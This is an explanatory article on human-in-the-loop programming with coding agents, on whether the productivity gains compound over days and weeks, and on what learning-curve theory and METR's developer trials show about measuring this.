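# AI-assisted programming over days and weeks, and whether its gains compound

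## What is human-in-the-loop software writing?

Human-in-the-loop software writing is a way of producing software in which an AI system writes the code and a person directs it, checks its work and decides what to keep. The AI system is usually a coding agent, a language model running inside a program that lets it read a project's files, edit code, run commands and react to the results. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. In each round of work, the person sets a task, the agent works on it for minutes or hours, and the person judges the result. The next task starts from whatever the last one left behind. Many programmers now work like this for weeks on end, but whether the rounds get faster as they accumulate is an open question. Answering it requires knowing fairly exactly what happens in one round and what carries over to the next.

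### From completion to chat to agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Given "the cat sat on the", it will almost certainly supply "mat", an example from the programmer Simon Willison's *How coding agents work*. Given the first line of a function, it will supply the rest. With code completion, the editor proposes the next few words or lines, and the programmer accepts them or keeps typing. With chat, the programmer can ask for a function in plain English and then ask for a change to it. Either way, the model returns only text. With chat alone, the programmer has to copy the code into the project, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat.

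A coding agent runs commands and returns their output to the model, so the person doesn't have to. Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes how OpenAI's version works. The program around the model sends it the task and a list of tools, such as one that runs terminal commands. The model then either writes a message to the person or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model writes a message without requesting a tool, and control returns to the person. Willison estimates that a simple version takes only a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes much more. In *What is agentic engineering?*, he calls the ability to run code the defining feature, because an agent that runs its code can discover that the code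 fails.

Programmers call the program around the model the harness, though usage varies. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Sebastian Raschka uses the word for the software layer that assembles the prompts, offers the tools, applies the edits and stores the memory. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (2026), Kief Morris of the consultancy Thoughtworks also includes the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that a team writes for its agents. The wider sense, everything around the model that shapes its work, is more useful for following a project over days, because a team can rewrite its checks and instructions at any time, whatever the maker of the tool does.

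### One round: adding a search box

Suppose the owner of a recipe website wants a search box at the top of every page. She opens the agent in the site's code folder and asks it to add one that searches titles and ingredients and shows a short message when nothing matches.

Practitioners disagree about how much to specify before the model writes code. In *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026*, Osmani (2026), who works on Google's Gemini models, describes having the model question him until the requirements and edge cases are written down. He then has it break the work into small steps before it writes any code. For quick prototypes, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who teaches at Stanford, would rather spend ten minutes on an inferior specification, let the agent build for twenty, and correct what he sees, according to his *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count*. Ng also deliberates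 at length when planning large systems, where a bad choice of database is hard to undo.

The agent first searches for the file that draws the header, reads how the site stores its recipes, and checks for existing code it could reuse. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides an agent's work into gathering context, acting and verifying, though it notes that these phases blend. An inline assistant that sees only the current file could not gather this context. The owner can ask for a plan before the agent changes anything. Once she agrees, the agent edits two or three files and runs the tests.

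A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the outcome with the expected one. A test for the search box might search for "lentil" and check that two recipes appear. Suppose the search finds only one because the other title begins with a capital L. The harness passes the failure message to the model, the model rewrites the comparison to ignore capitalization, and the harness runs the tests again. Nobody has to be present for this. If the harness includes a web browser, the agent can also open the page, type into the box and look for errors in the browser's log.

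When the tests pass, the agent saves its work as a commit. A commit is a recorded change to a project's files, with a unique ID, an author, a time and a short message describing the change, as GitHub's *Commits* explains. Osmani commits after every small task so he can return to the last good version if the next edit goes wrong. The commits sit on a branch, a separate line of development, so they don't change the main code.

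The agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add its changes to the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the owner can see the changed lines, the commit history, and the results of automated checks there, and can comment on any single line. She then reviews the changes, which means reading and judging them, and finds two problems that no test covered. The search box hides the menu on a phone, and the search finds recipes that she has drafted but not published. The agent had no way to know that drafts should stay hidden, because she had never stated that rule.

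She writes both points as comments. On GitHub, a comment that mentions Copilot starts a new session on the same pull request. Since September 2025, each new session has kept the context of the earlier ones. Before that, the agent explored the project and reread the same files each time (GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025)). The agent edits, tests and commits again. The owner looks again and merges the pull request, which puts the changes into the main code and ends the round. Osmani merges only code he has understood. When the model produces something convoluted, he asks it to add explanatory comments or rewrites the code in simpler terms himself.

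She could have watched more closely, or less. Claude Code's manual mode requires approval for every file edit and command. In its automatic mode, now the usual default, a classifier checks most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the person may not be involved until the end. Morris points out that "humans in the loop" often refers to gatekeepers, who inspect each line and fix bad results directly. He prefers people "on the loop", who instead change the harness that produced the bad result. Vibe coding involves the least supervision. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for prompting a model while forgetting that the code exists.

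Software writing is best called human-in-the-loop if, at least once per round, a person sets the task, judges the result and decides what stays. An owner who never reads the code still meets this minimum by trying out a search box and accepting or rejecting it. The definition excludes a scheduled routine that collects bug reports every hour and fixes the bugs without anyone approving the fixes. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends such routines, which run with no human in real time until someone turns them off, for recurring, well-defined work.

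### Three loops at three speeds

The round on the search box contained faster cycles and was itself part of a slower one. *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* (Ng, 2026) separates these cycles by speed for a new product built from scratch.

In what Ng calls the agentic coding loop, the agent builds and tests a new version every few minutes until the software meets its specification. When Ng was making a typing practice app for his daughter, his agent could work for around an hour at a time, checking its work in a browser several times before returning to him.

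In the developer feedback loop, a person looks at the product and redirects the agent at intervals of tens of minutes to hours. For the typing app, Ng changed his mind about the visual design, which cat costumes his daughter could unlock, and how an adult logs in. In 2025, he and many other developers spent much of this loop finding bugs by hand and asking the agent to fix them. Agents have since become better at testing their own code, and he now focuses more on what the product should do.

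The external feedback loop involves people other than the developer. Friends or early testers try the product, or the developer runs an A/B test, which shows different versions to different users and compares what they do. This usually takes hours, and sometimes days or weeks.

Each slower loop steers the faster one inside it. Outside users' reactions change the developer's idea of the product, which changes the specification, which determines what the agent builds next. On the recipe site, a week of visitors' searches might reveal that people type in whatever is in their fridge, several ingredients at a time. The search box does not handle such searches, and testing on Monday would not have revealed that people make them.

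An eight-hour day has room for 96 builds at one every five minutes, or eight reviews at one an hour. A working week has room for two trials with visitors if each lasts two days. These numbers are only illustrative, and Ng's own ranges are one experienced developer's impressions of small new products, not measurements. Even so, the loops differ enough in length that the exact figures do not change the conclusion that a faster agent shortens the inner loop but not the two-day trial.

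Ng also argues that the middle loop still needs a person because humans know more than the AI system about the users and the setting in which the product has to work. He calls this a context advantage, a term he prefers to "taste", which many people use for what humans contribute. As long as humans have this advantage, somebody has to give the system what it lacks, and the unpublished recipes are a small example. The need for a person therefore looks less permanent than "taste" would suggest, because the agent can read whatever the owner has written down the next time it works. Ng notes that some teams already use AI to analyse usage data and summarise what customers write, which also narrows the advantage. It is unclear how much of what a product's owner knows could ever go into a file, and Ng does not try to settle this in his letter.

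### What can differ between Monday and Friday

On Friday the owner comes back to ask for a filter by cooking time. The task is about as large as the search box was, but the round may go quite differently because the code, the harness, her skill, the amount of computing, or the model may have changed since then.

The code is different on Friday because it includes Monday's work. The agent can reuse the part that searches the recipes, and it tends to follow whatever patterns it finds in a project, including bad ones. If Monday's code was messy, Friday's task starts with technical debt, the shortcuts and needless complexity that slow down later changes.

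Both the owner and the tool's maker change the harness. The owner may have kept Monday's tests, which now check that the search box still works while the agent works on the filter. She may also have added a line about unpublished recipes to a rules file, a text file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Claude Code also saves some notes of its own. Ng often tells his agent to fix a fault and update the specification, and perhaps the test plan, so that later rounds check for the same fault. The tool's maker may ship an update overnight. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* reports that by May 2026 the major harnesses had all added a command that keeps an agent working from a single prompt. Each time the agent tries to stop, Anthropic's version has a second model check whether it has reached the goal.

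The person also learns to work with the models. Osmani describes this as a skill with patterns to learn, and one of his own lessons was to stop asking for large pieces of code at once, after struggling to untangle the inconsistent and duplicated code that came back. The owner also learns about her product. Ng remarks that the first versions of many of his apps had confusing designs, and that no amount of work on the initial specification would have shown him this.

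Computing is the easiest of the five to overlook. Many agents have a setting for reasoning effort, which determines how much text the model generates while working through a problem before it answers. She can turn this up, run several agents side by side, or have a fresh one review the first one's code. Anthropic counts the choice of model and effort level among the biggest influences on what a loop costs. Friday's round may therefore go better than Monday's only because she paid for more computing. In that case nothing has accumulated, and she will have to pay for the extra computing again next Monday to get the same improvement.

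Finally, the model itself can change. A user can switch between a cheaper model and a stronger one in the middle of a session, and the maker can release or withdraw models on its own schedule. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and by that Friday it was no longer available, as Sugi (2026) notes in *This Week in AI*. The Batch (2026) connects the suspension to US government restrictions on who could use the model. If someone used Fable 5 that Wednesday and compared their speed with their speed a week later, the difference would reflect the change of model as well as anything they had learned or written down.

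Using a model all week does not ordinarily change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine which text it produces. Willison calls models stateless, meaning that each run starts from "the same blank slate" and a model appears to remember a conversation only because the harness resends all of it with every new message. That text has a size limit. When a session approaches the limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on. A new session starts without the old conversation.

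Using a model to work on a recipe site doesn't change its weights. Changing them takes further training, which the maker may do for its next release. Some makers also publish their weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so that others can train the model further.

When an agent avoids a mistake on Friday that it made on Monday, with the same model and settings, something other than a change in its weights caused the improvement. A person or the harness may have saved a note, a test or a piece of code that steered it away from the mistake, or the owner may have worded her request better. The improvement may also be luck, since a model can produce different code from the same prompt. Willison writes that language models do not learn from their past mistakes, but coding agents can if people deliberately update the instructions and the harness. If the owner deleted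 her notes and tests on Thursday night, the agent would start Friday's session with only the code and its commit history from that week.

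## What would it mean for the gains to compound?

If the owner of the recipe site builds Friday's filter faster than she could have without an agent, her gain may be level or compounding. A level gain raises her speed once, for example to one and a half times what it was, and keeps it there. A compounding gain helps produce the next gain, so her speed keeps growing. The tests and reusable code from this week let her finish more next week, including more tests and reusable code, which speed up the week after.

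Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development*, draws a similar distinction for whole countries. He separates "level effects", which lift an economy onto a higher path without changing how fast it grows, from "growth effects", which change the growth rate. He complains that even sophisticated discussions leave it unclear which of the two they mean. A level effect can take years to arrive in full, and until then it looks like growth. In his example, a country removes an inefficiency that reduces its output by 5%. If the benefit arrives over ten years, it adds only half a percentage point to annual growth during those years and nothing afterward. Likewise, a programmer who becomes 50% faster over 20 working days and then stops improving appears, during those 20 days, to be improving by 2% a day.

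### A simple model

Suppose that speed changes by the same percentage every night:

tomorrow's speed = today's speed × (1 + g − d)

Here g is how much today's work adds to later speed, for instance through a test that catches a fault next week. The drag, d, is how much it takes away, for instance through duplicated code that somebody has to untangle. If g is 5% and d is 2%, speed grows by 3% a day. The model is only an illustration, and in a real project g and d would change with the task, the state of the code and the people.

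Let 1 be the speed of the same person without AI. The table compares three projects over 40 working days, or about two months.

| Project | Speed on day 1 | Speed on day 20 | Speed on day 40 | Days' worth of work done in 20 days | Days' worth of work done in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 1.5 throughout | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Growing: starts at 1, gains 3% a day | 1.0 | 1.75 | 3.17 | 27 | 75 |
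| Slowing: starts at 1.5, loses 3% a day | 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 23 | 35 |

The growing project is slower than the steady one for its first 14 days, and its total doesn't catch up until day 27. The slowing project drops below speed 1 after about 13 days, so from then on the owner would be working faster if the project had never used AI. After 20 days she has still done 23 days' worth of work, which looks like a modest success, but by day 30 her total has fallen behind what she would have done without AI.

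Useful tests and harmful clutter can both accumulate while speed holds steady. With g and d both at 4%, they pile up equally fast and speed stays at 1.5. If she then cleaned up the clutter, her speed would start to rise. Whether drag is this large in practice depends on the complexity of real code, which researchers have measured separately.

A few good days are not enough to distinguish these projects. The steady project runs at 1.5 every day, the slowing one averages about 1.5 over its first three days, and the growing one averages about 1.5 on days 13 to 16. Suppose a day's output is typically 30% above or below its average because some tasks are harder than others. A five-day average is then uncertain by about 13%, but the steady and slowing projects differ by only 6% over their first five days.

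The formula assumes that a fast day adds more to later speed than a slow day does. Without this, gains can still accumulate, but they don't compound. If each day's work added a fixed 0.03 to speed, however fast the day had been, the project would do about 26 days' worth of work in 20 days and 63 in 40. After 20 days, its total would be barely distinguishable from the growing project's.

Growth of 3% a day also can't last. Speed would double about every 24 working days and increase about 1,600-fold over a working year of 250 days. Any project that grew this fast for a few weeks would eventually have to slow down.

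### Learning curves

A fourth shape, which rises and then flattens, has much more evidence. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour hours needed to build the Nth airframe were proportional to N^(−1/3), so hours fall by about 20% each time the number built doubles (Geanakoplos, *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*). The tenth airframe takes 46% of the hours of the first, and the hundredth takes 22%. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) reports the same slope for fighters, bombers and transport planes, and calls it the 80% curve. Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, and *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) notes that he offered three explanations for it.

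Each doubling of total output requires as many new airframes as all the earlier ones together, so the daily gain shrinks. At one airframe a day, Wright's formula implies that speed rises by 26% from the first day to the second, by 3% from the tenth to the eleventh, and by less than 1% from the thirty-ninth to the fortieth. Around the tenth day, this builder would look just like the growing project in the table. A faster builder also reaches the next doubling sooner, but this feedback is weak. If the builder works full days and finishes more airframes as speed rises, speed doubles each time the total number of days worked roughly quadruples.

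 Speed on day 40, for example, is only about twice the speed on day 10.

Psychologists found a similar pattern in individual practice. In 1899, Bryan and Harter reported that Morse code operators were four or five times as productive after ten months as in their first month. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, give a common equation for such curves:

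dq/dt = b(c − q)

Here q is current speed, c is the highest speed the person can reach by this method, and b sets how quickly the remaining gap closes. Someone who starts at speed 1, has a ceiling of 2, and closes a tenth of the gap every day does about 31 days' worth of work in 20 days, nearly the same as the steady project. In 40 days they do about 70, which is closer to the growing project. By then their speed is 1.98, so they have almost no room left to improve.

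Jovanovic and Nyarko think that productivity growth on any single process probably has a limit, though the gains before that limit can reach several hundred percent. In their model, a worker repeats a decision without knowing the best choice and learns something about it from each attempt. When an activity involves many such decisions and a mistake in one reduces the value of the others, productivity growth can accelerate before it levels off. So accelerating gains during the first weeks don't rule out a limit.

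The economist Kenneth Arrow built learning by doing into the theory of growth in 1962. According to Geanakoplos, he concluded from the psychology of his day that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. If he was right, gains could level off on one kind of task but continue across programming as a whole, since developers keep meeting new problems. But *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that a firm's experience faded over time and that only part of it carried over to the next generation of an aircraft. Some of what a programmer learns about one AI model may likewise be useless with its successor.

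### What imitates compounding

The Liberty ships of the Second World War show how easily other causes can be mistaken for learning. American yards built more than 2,500 of these cargo ships to a single design. At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour, and the record, set in 1943, was 406,000. Economists long treated the programme as a particularly clean case of learning by doing. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found other explanations in the yard's records. Calship had kept adding cranes and welding equipment, and the two investments that created its building berths made up only a third of its total investment. Quality had fallen, and more than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures. The first ships had also taken longer to build because the yard itself was still under construction. After accounting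 for these and a few smaller changes, Thompson found that learning explained almost none of the improvement.

More computing can raise programmers' output, as the cranes raised output at Calship. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company for 28 months. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the extra output may therefore have come from the higher spending.

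A single model release increases speed in one step, which is easy to recognise if the release date is known, but several releases within a year produce a series of steps that looks like steady growth in monthly data. It isn't clear how large these steps are. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) added studies one by one in order of publication and found that the pooled gain settled at about a third of a standard deviation, even though models had improved. This is weaker evidence that the steps are small than it may seem, because a running average that includes all the older studies responds slowly to new ones.

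Novelty distorts results from the first weeks, and can push them up or down. People may put extra effort into a tool they have just received, and the gain shrinks when the excitement wears off. Or they may lose the first days to installation and failed experiments, which makes the following week look like rapid growth. At the shipyards, low productivity on roughly the first dozen ships could explain perhaps half of the wartime improvement. The recipe owner has the same problem if she starts her record on the day she installs the agent.

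She can also appear faster by choosing different tasks. As she learns what the agent does well, she may give it more of those jobs and postpone the others. Knowing what to delegate is a skill, but her record would overstate how much faster she has become at the work as a whole. If she postpones the hard jobs until a later month, that month will look slow.

The choice of what to count matters at least as much. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used typed characters as a stand-in for productivity and found that the monthly total grew by 587 characters a month among AI users and by 75 among other developers. But more typing doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, gives low reliability to Google's statements that AI generated 25%, then 50%, then 75% of its new code. Google disclosed no method for these figures, and they measure only AI's share of the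 code. A company's share could rise from 25% to 75% without it shipping any more features. The review also finds that self-reported and vendor-reported gains are the largest and independently measured gains the smallest, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes.

### What each kind of study can detect

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses AI or which tasks they use it for. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (METR, 2026) describes such a trial with open-source developers, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The developers estimated how long each task would take without AI before a random draw decided whether they could use it. The analysis compares the actual times, adjusting for these estimates, so developers can't make AI look good by saving easy tasks for it. They can still keep tasks out of the trial or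 decline to take part. METR thinks this happened, and that the speed-up among the missing developers and tasks could be much higher than the one it measured.

Randomisation does less to rule out the other things that can look like compounding gains. Only the AI tasks benefit from a new model, extra computing or the appeal of a new tool, so all of these show up in a trial as effects of AI. Researchers have to hold the model and the amount of computing fixed, and run the trial long enough for the novelty to fade. They also have to define a finished task strictly enough that a quick but useless change doesn't count.

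A trial that randomises single tasks has a more serious weakness for studying compounding. A test that a developer writes with AI on Monday also helps with Thursday's task, even if that task is assigned to be done without AI. Messy code from Monday likewise slows down later tasks, whether they are done with or without AI. These effects reach both sides of the comparison, so they largely cancel out. Such a trial can measure a steady gain well, but to detect a growing one, researchers would have to randomise whole projects or teams and follow them for weeks.

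A difference-in-differences study can estimate the effect of AI without random assignment. It takes the change in people's output after they adopt AI and subtracts the change over the same period among people whose use of AI stayed the same. If everyone at a company starts splitting their work into smaller pull requests, and the number of pull requests rises by 10% in both groups as a result, the subtraction removes that increase. The method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have followed the same trend. It fails if, for example, the keenest developers adopt AI and start working longer hours in the same month.

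He and colleagues used this method to try to separate a one-time jump from a gain that grows with use. In their preferred version, pull requests per developer rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI, and by April 2026 the total gain was 46%, most of it associated with accumulated use. This doesn't establish compounding, because their equation uses the logarithm of the AI-written lines a developer has accumulated, which is the form of a learning curve. Each doubling of those lines goes with only about 2% more pull requests. But the researchers chose this form in advance, so the fit doesn't show that a curve with constant growth would fit worse.

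Causation could also run the other way, since developers who ship more accumulate more AI-written lines. He and colleagues therefore call the link with accumulated use an association. They also tried two stricter methods that compare each adopter only with developers who had not yet adopted. The estimated average effect of adoption fell from about 42% to 14% with one method and 18% with the other, and neither figure was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to the date rather than to AI use.

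The study also could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Three major models were released during the study period, and when the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after adoption, 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. A simple learning curve would not flatten and then rise so sharply. Many of the developers had adopted AI soon after June 2025, so their ninth month fell in the spring of 2026, when they had newer models and were spending much more on computing.

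The weakest of the three designs is the before-and-after record, in which someone logs their own output over time. On its own, it can't rule out any of the imitators. Arrow called projections from a trend "basically a confession of ignorance", and Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* illustrates the problem with an imaginary solar industry. Costs fall by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to experience, and each fall in price doubles demand. A plot of costs against the total number of panels ever made then shows a perfect learning curve, even though experience did nothing to lower costs.

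The remedy is to find cases where experience didn't grow steadily with time. Wartime production is one, because governments ordered sudden increases and cuts for military reasons. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used it to separate the effects of experience and time, and by Clancy's account they attributed 67% of the fall in labour hours and 40% of the fall in total unit costs to experience. So the Liberty ships show that the raw curve can exaggerate learning by doing, but they don't prove that such learning is an illusion. A programmer's own record becomes more useful if she notes the model, settings and spending for every task, estimates each task's size beforehand, and includes some weeks in which she works much less than usual.

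### A test with saved copies

Unlike a shipyard, a software project can be copied at different stages, which makes a controlled test possible. A researcher could save the recipe site, including its tests and rules files, on days 1, 21 and 41, then randomly assign the copies to developers who have never seen it. Every developer would get the same new tasks, model and spending limit. The tasks would have to make sense on every copy, and judges who don't know which copy a result came from would decide whether it works. If developers finish sooner on the later copies, the project itself has become easier to work on, since new models, computing, novelty and the choice of tasks could not explain the difference.

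Testing for compounding takes at least three copies, because it requires comparing the rate of growth in one period with the rate in the next. In the model, the growing project speeds up by 81% between days 1 and 21 and by another 81% between days 21 and 41. The practice curve with a ceiling of 2 speeds up by 88% in the first period but only 6% in the second. With copies from only days 1 and 21, the practice curve would look better, even though it is about to flatten.

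Equal percentage gains would still not show whether earlier gains had caused the later ones. To check this, the researcher could run parallel versions of the project for the full 40 days and delete the accumulated tests and notes from some of them every night. If those versions kept growing just as fast as the others, the tests and notes would not be the source of the growth.

Saved copies leave out whatever the owner has learned herself, so measuring that requires a different comparison. Clancy describes a study by Levitt, List and Syverson of a car plant where the defect rate fell quickly as production ramped up. A second shift started midway through the year. After a week of training, its workers matched the first shift's defect rate on their first full day. Most of what the first shift had learned had evidently been built into the plant's procedures. Likewise, if a newcomer to the recipe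 site could soon work on it as fast as its owner, most of her gains would be in the code and the harness. Otherwise, she would take a good part of them with her if she left.

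## How much faster does AI make a programmer on a single task?

Most randomised evidence on AI-assisted programming comes from single tasks that take minutes or hours. The early trials found large time savings. In one, freelancers wrote a small web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 21% to 89%, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26% in three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company.

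It is hard to infer from either result how much AI speeds up ordinary work on a large project. A basic web server is a short, self-contained exercise, and the model had probably seen many similar ones in training. The number of completed tasks can rise simply because people split their work into smaller pieces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR designed to avoid both problems.

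### Sixteen developers in their own projects

METR recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and METR asked for tasks that would take at most two hours.

The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. The developers usually recorded their screens and reported their own hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

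They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%, so a slowdown is likely but its size is uncertain. The raw averages differed by more, 34%, because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, which Becker and colleagues corrected for.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. At that rate, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI would have taken 76 with it, but it took 119. Even after the trial, they believed AI had saved them 20%. The outside experts METR asked were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine learning experts predicting 38%.

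The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI, so they had a reasonable idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after dozens of hours of using it.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled the screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds, and 84 hours were good enough to analyse. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and even a rejected suggestion takes time to request, wait for and read.

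Engineers elsewhere describe a similar shift. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed professionals twice, six months apart, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. Directing, evaluating and correcting the AI's output, which the paper calls "supervisory engineering work", partly replaces it. These are self-reports, so they are better evidence of how engineers spend their time than of how fast they work.

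Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI performed worse in such settings.
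- The AI was unreliable, and most developers reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, much as the recipe site's agent didn't know that drafts should stay hidden.

Becker and colleagues found evidence against six other explanations, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. The evidence on the remaining nine is unclear. For example, developers produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but they may have done more than the task required or just written wordier code. With 16 developers, the trial was too small to test 20 explanations separately, and the researchers call this part of their evidence speculative.

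One participant was the sole active maintainer of a million-line project that imitates much of a web browser. The maintainer completed 19 tasks on weekends over about five weeks, nine of them with AI. When asked to write tests, the agent didn't follow conventions visible in neighbouring files, so the maintainer kept correcting the prompt. Eventually the agent would produce three or four good tests in a row, then make serious mistakes, and the maintainer would restart the session with the same prompt. One batch of tests took four hours and 20 minutes instead of the estimated one hour.

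The maintainer nevertheless found this more engaging than typing out dozens of similar tests. Other participants told METR that working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why AI felt faster than it was, since easier work can seem to take less time. The maintainer's worst tasks don't establish a slowdown on their own, because some estimates were also badly wrong for tasks done without AI. One bug fix, for example, took six minutes by hand instead of the estimated 20. Only the average over many tasks can separate the effect of AI from ordinary misjudgement.

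### The repeat of late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common among open-source developers.

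| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If speed without AI is 1, these changes in time correspond to speeds of about 0.84, 1.22 and 1.04. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. But METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than measured, and that the trial has become an unreliable way to measure it.

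The trial's first problem was that a growing share of developers refused to join, because joining meant giving up AI on half of their tasks. Those who expected the most from AI had the most to lose, so the trial missed many of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

Among the developers who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that might take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

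Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on five of them and halves the time on the other five, cutting the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up from a trial, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI. Even a perfectly run trial would then find a saving of only about 8%.

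Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the ones they did finish would make working without AI look faster than it is.

Finally, agents made it hard to measure how long a task took. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Someone who works on two tasks at once for two hours and logs two hours for each has recorded four hours of work. Even with accurate logs, a trial that compares one task at a time can miss much of the benefit of running several agents at once.

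Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is, so METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound. It isn't a strict one, because some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they used AI, and comparing hours doesn't account for that. METR also thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

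An outside analyst tried to estimate the size of the bias from METR's public data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports a time saving of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who appeared to gain the most. If half of the tasks and developers are missing, and the missing ones resemble the upper end of those observed, the saving is about 20%. This calculation is rough, and savings on the missing tasks could be far outside the observed range, such as the 90% saved when a task takes two hours instead of 20.

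METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the second trial suggests that newer models "cause material acceleration". This is plausible, but the measured effects are too uncertain to establish it, so the conclusion depends heavily on what participants told METR and on the likely direction of the bias.

### Newer experiments

Later experiments avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe for a web page. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so its users had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

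The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then extended their game with only the chatbot, and most of the agent group's advantage disappeared. After adjusting for how well the first version worked, the agent group did worse on the extension. Part of the time an agent saves on one task may therefore be lost on the next, at least when the person has to continue without it. In ordinary work programmers would usually still have the agent, and the experiment doesn't measure how much their weaker understanding would matter then.

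METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also uses a fixed task, but its 1.8-fold speed-up is for people using a newer model compared with people using an older one, rather than with people using no AI.

### Time saved and value added

Because developers are reluctant to work without AI, another method is to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff generated in January 2026. A language model read condensed versions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. The researcher measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the staff member typed at least one message.

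By this measure, AI made the staff between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks in the transcripts. These figures are far higher than those from the trials, and the researcher treats them as a soft upper limit. The language model's estimates were usually higher than the 34 human estimates they were checked against. Counting only typed messages may also understate the time people spend, because someone who reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing doesn't appear to be working.

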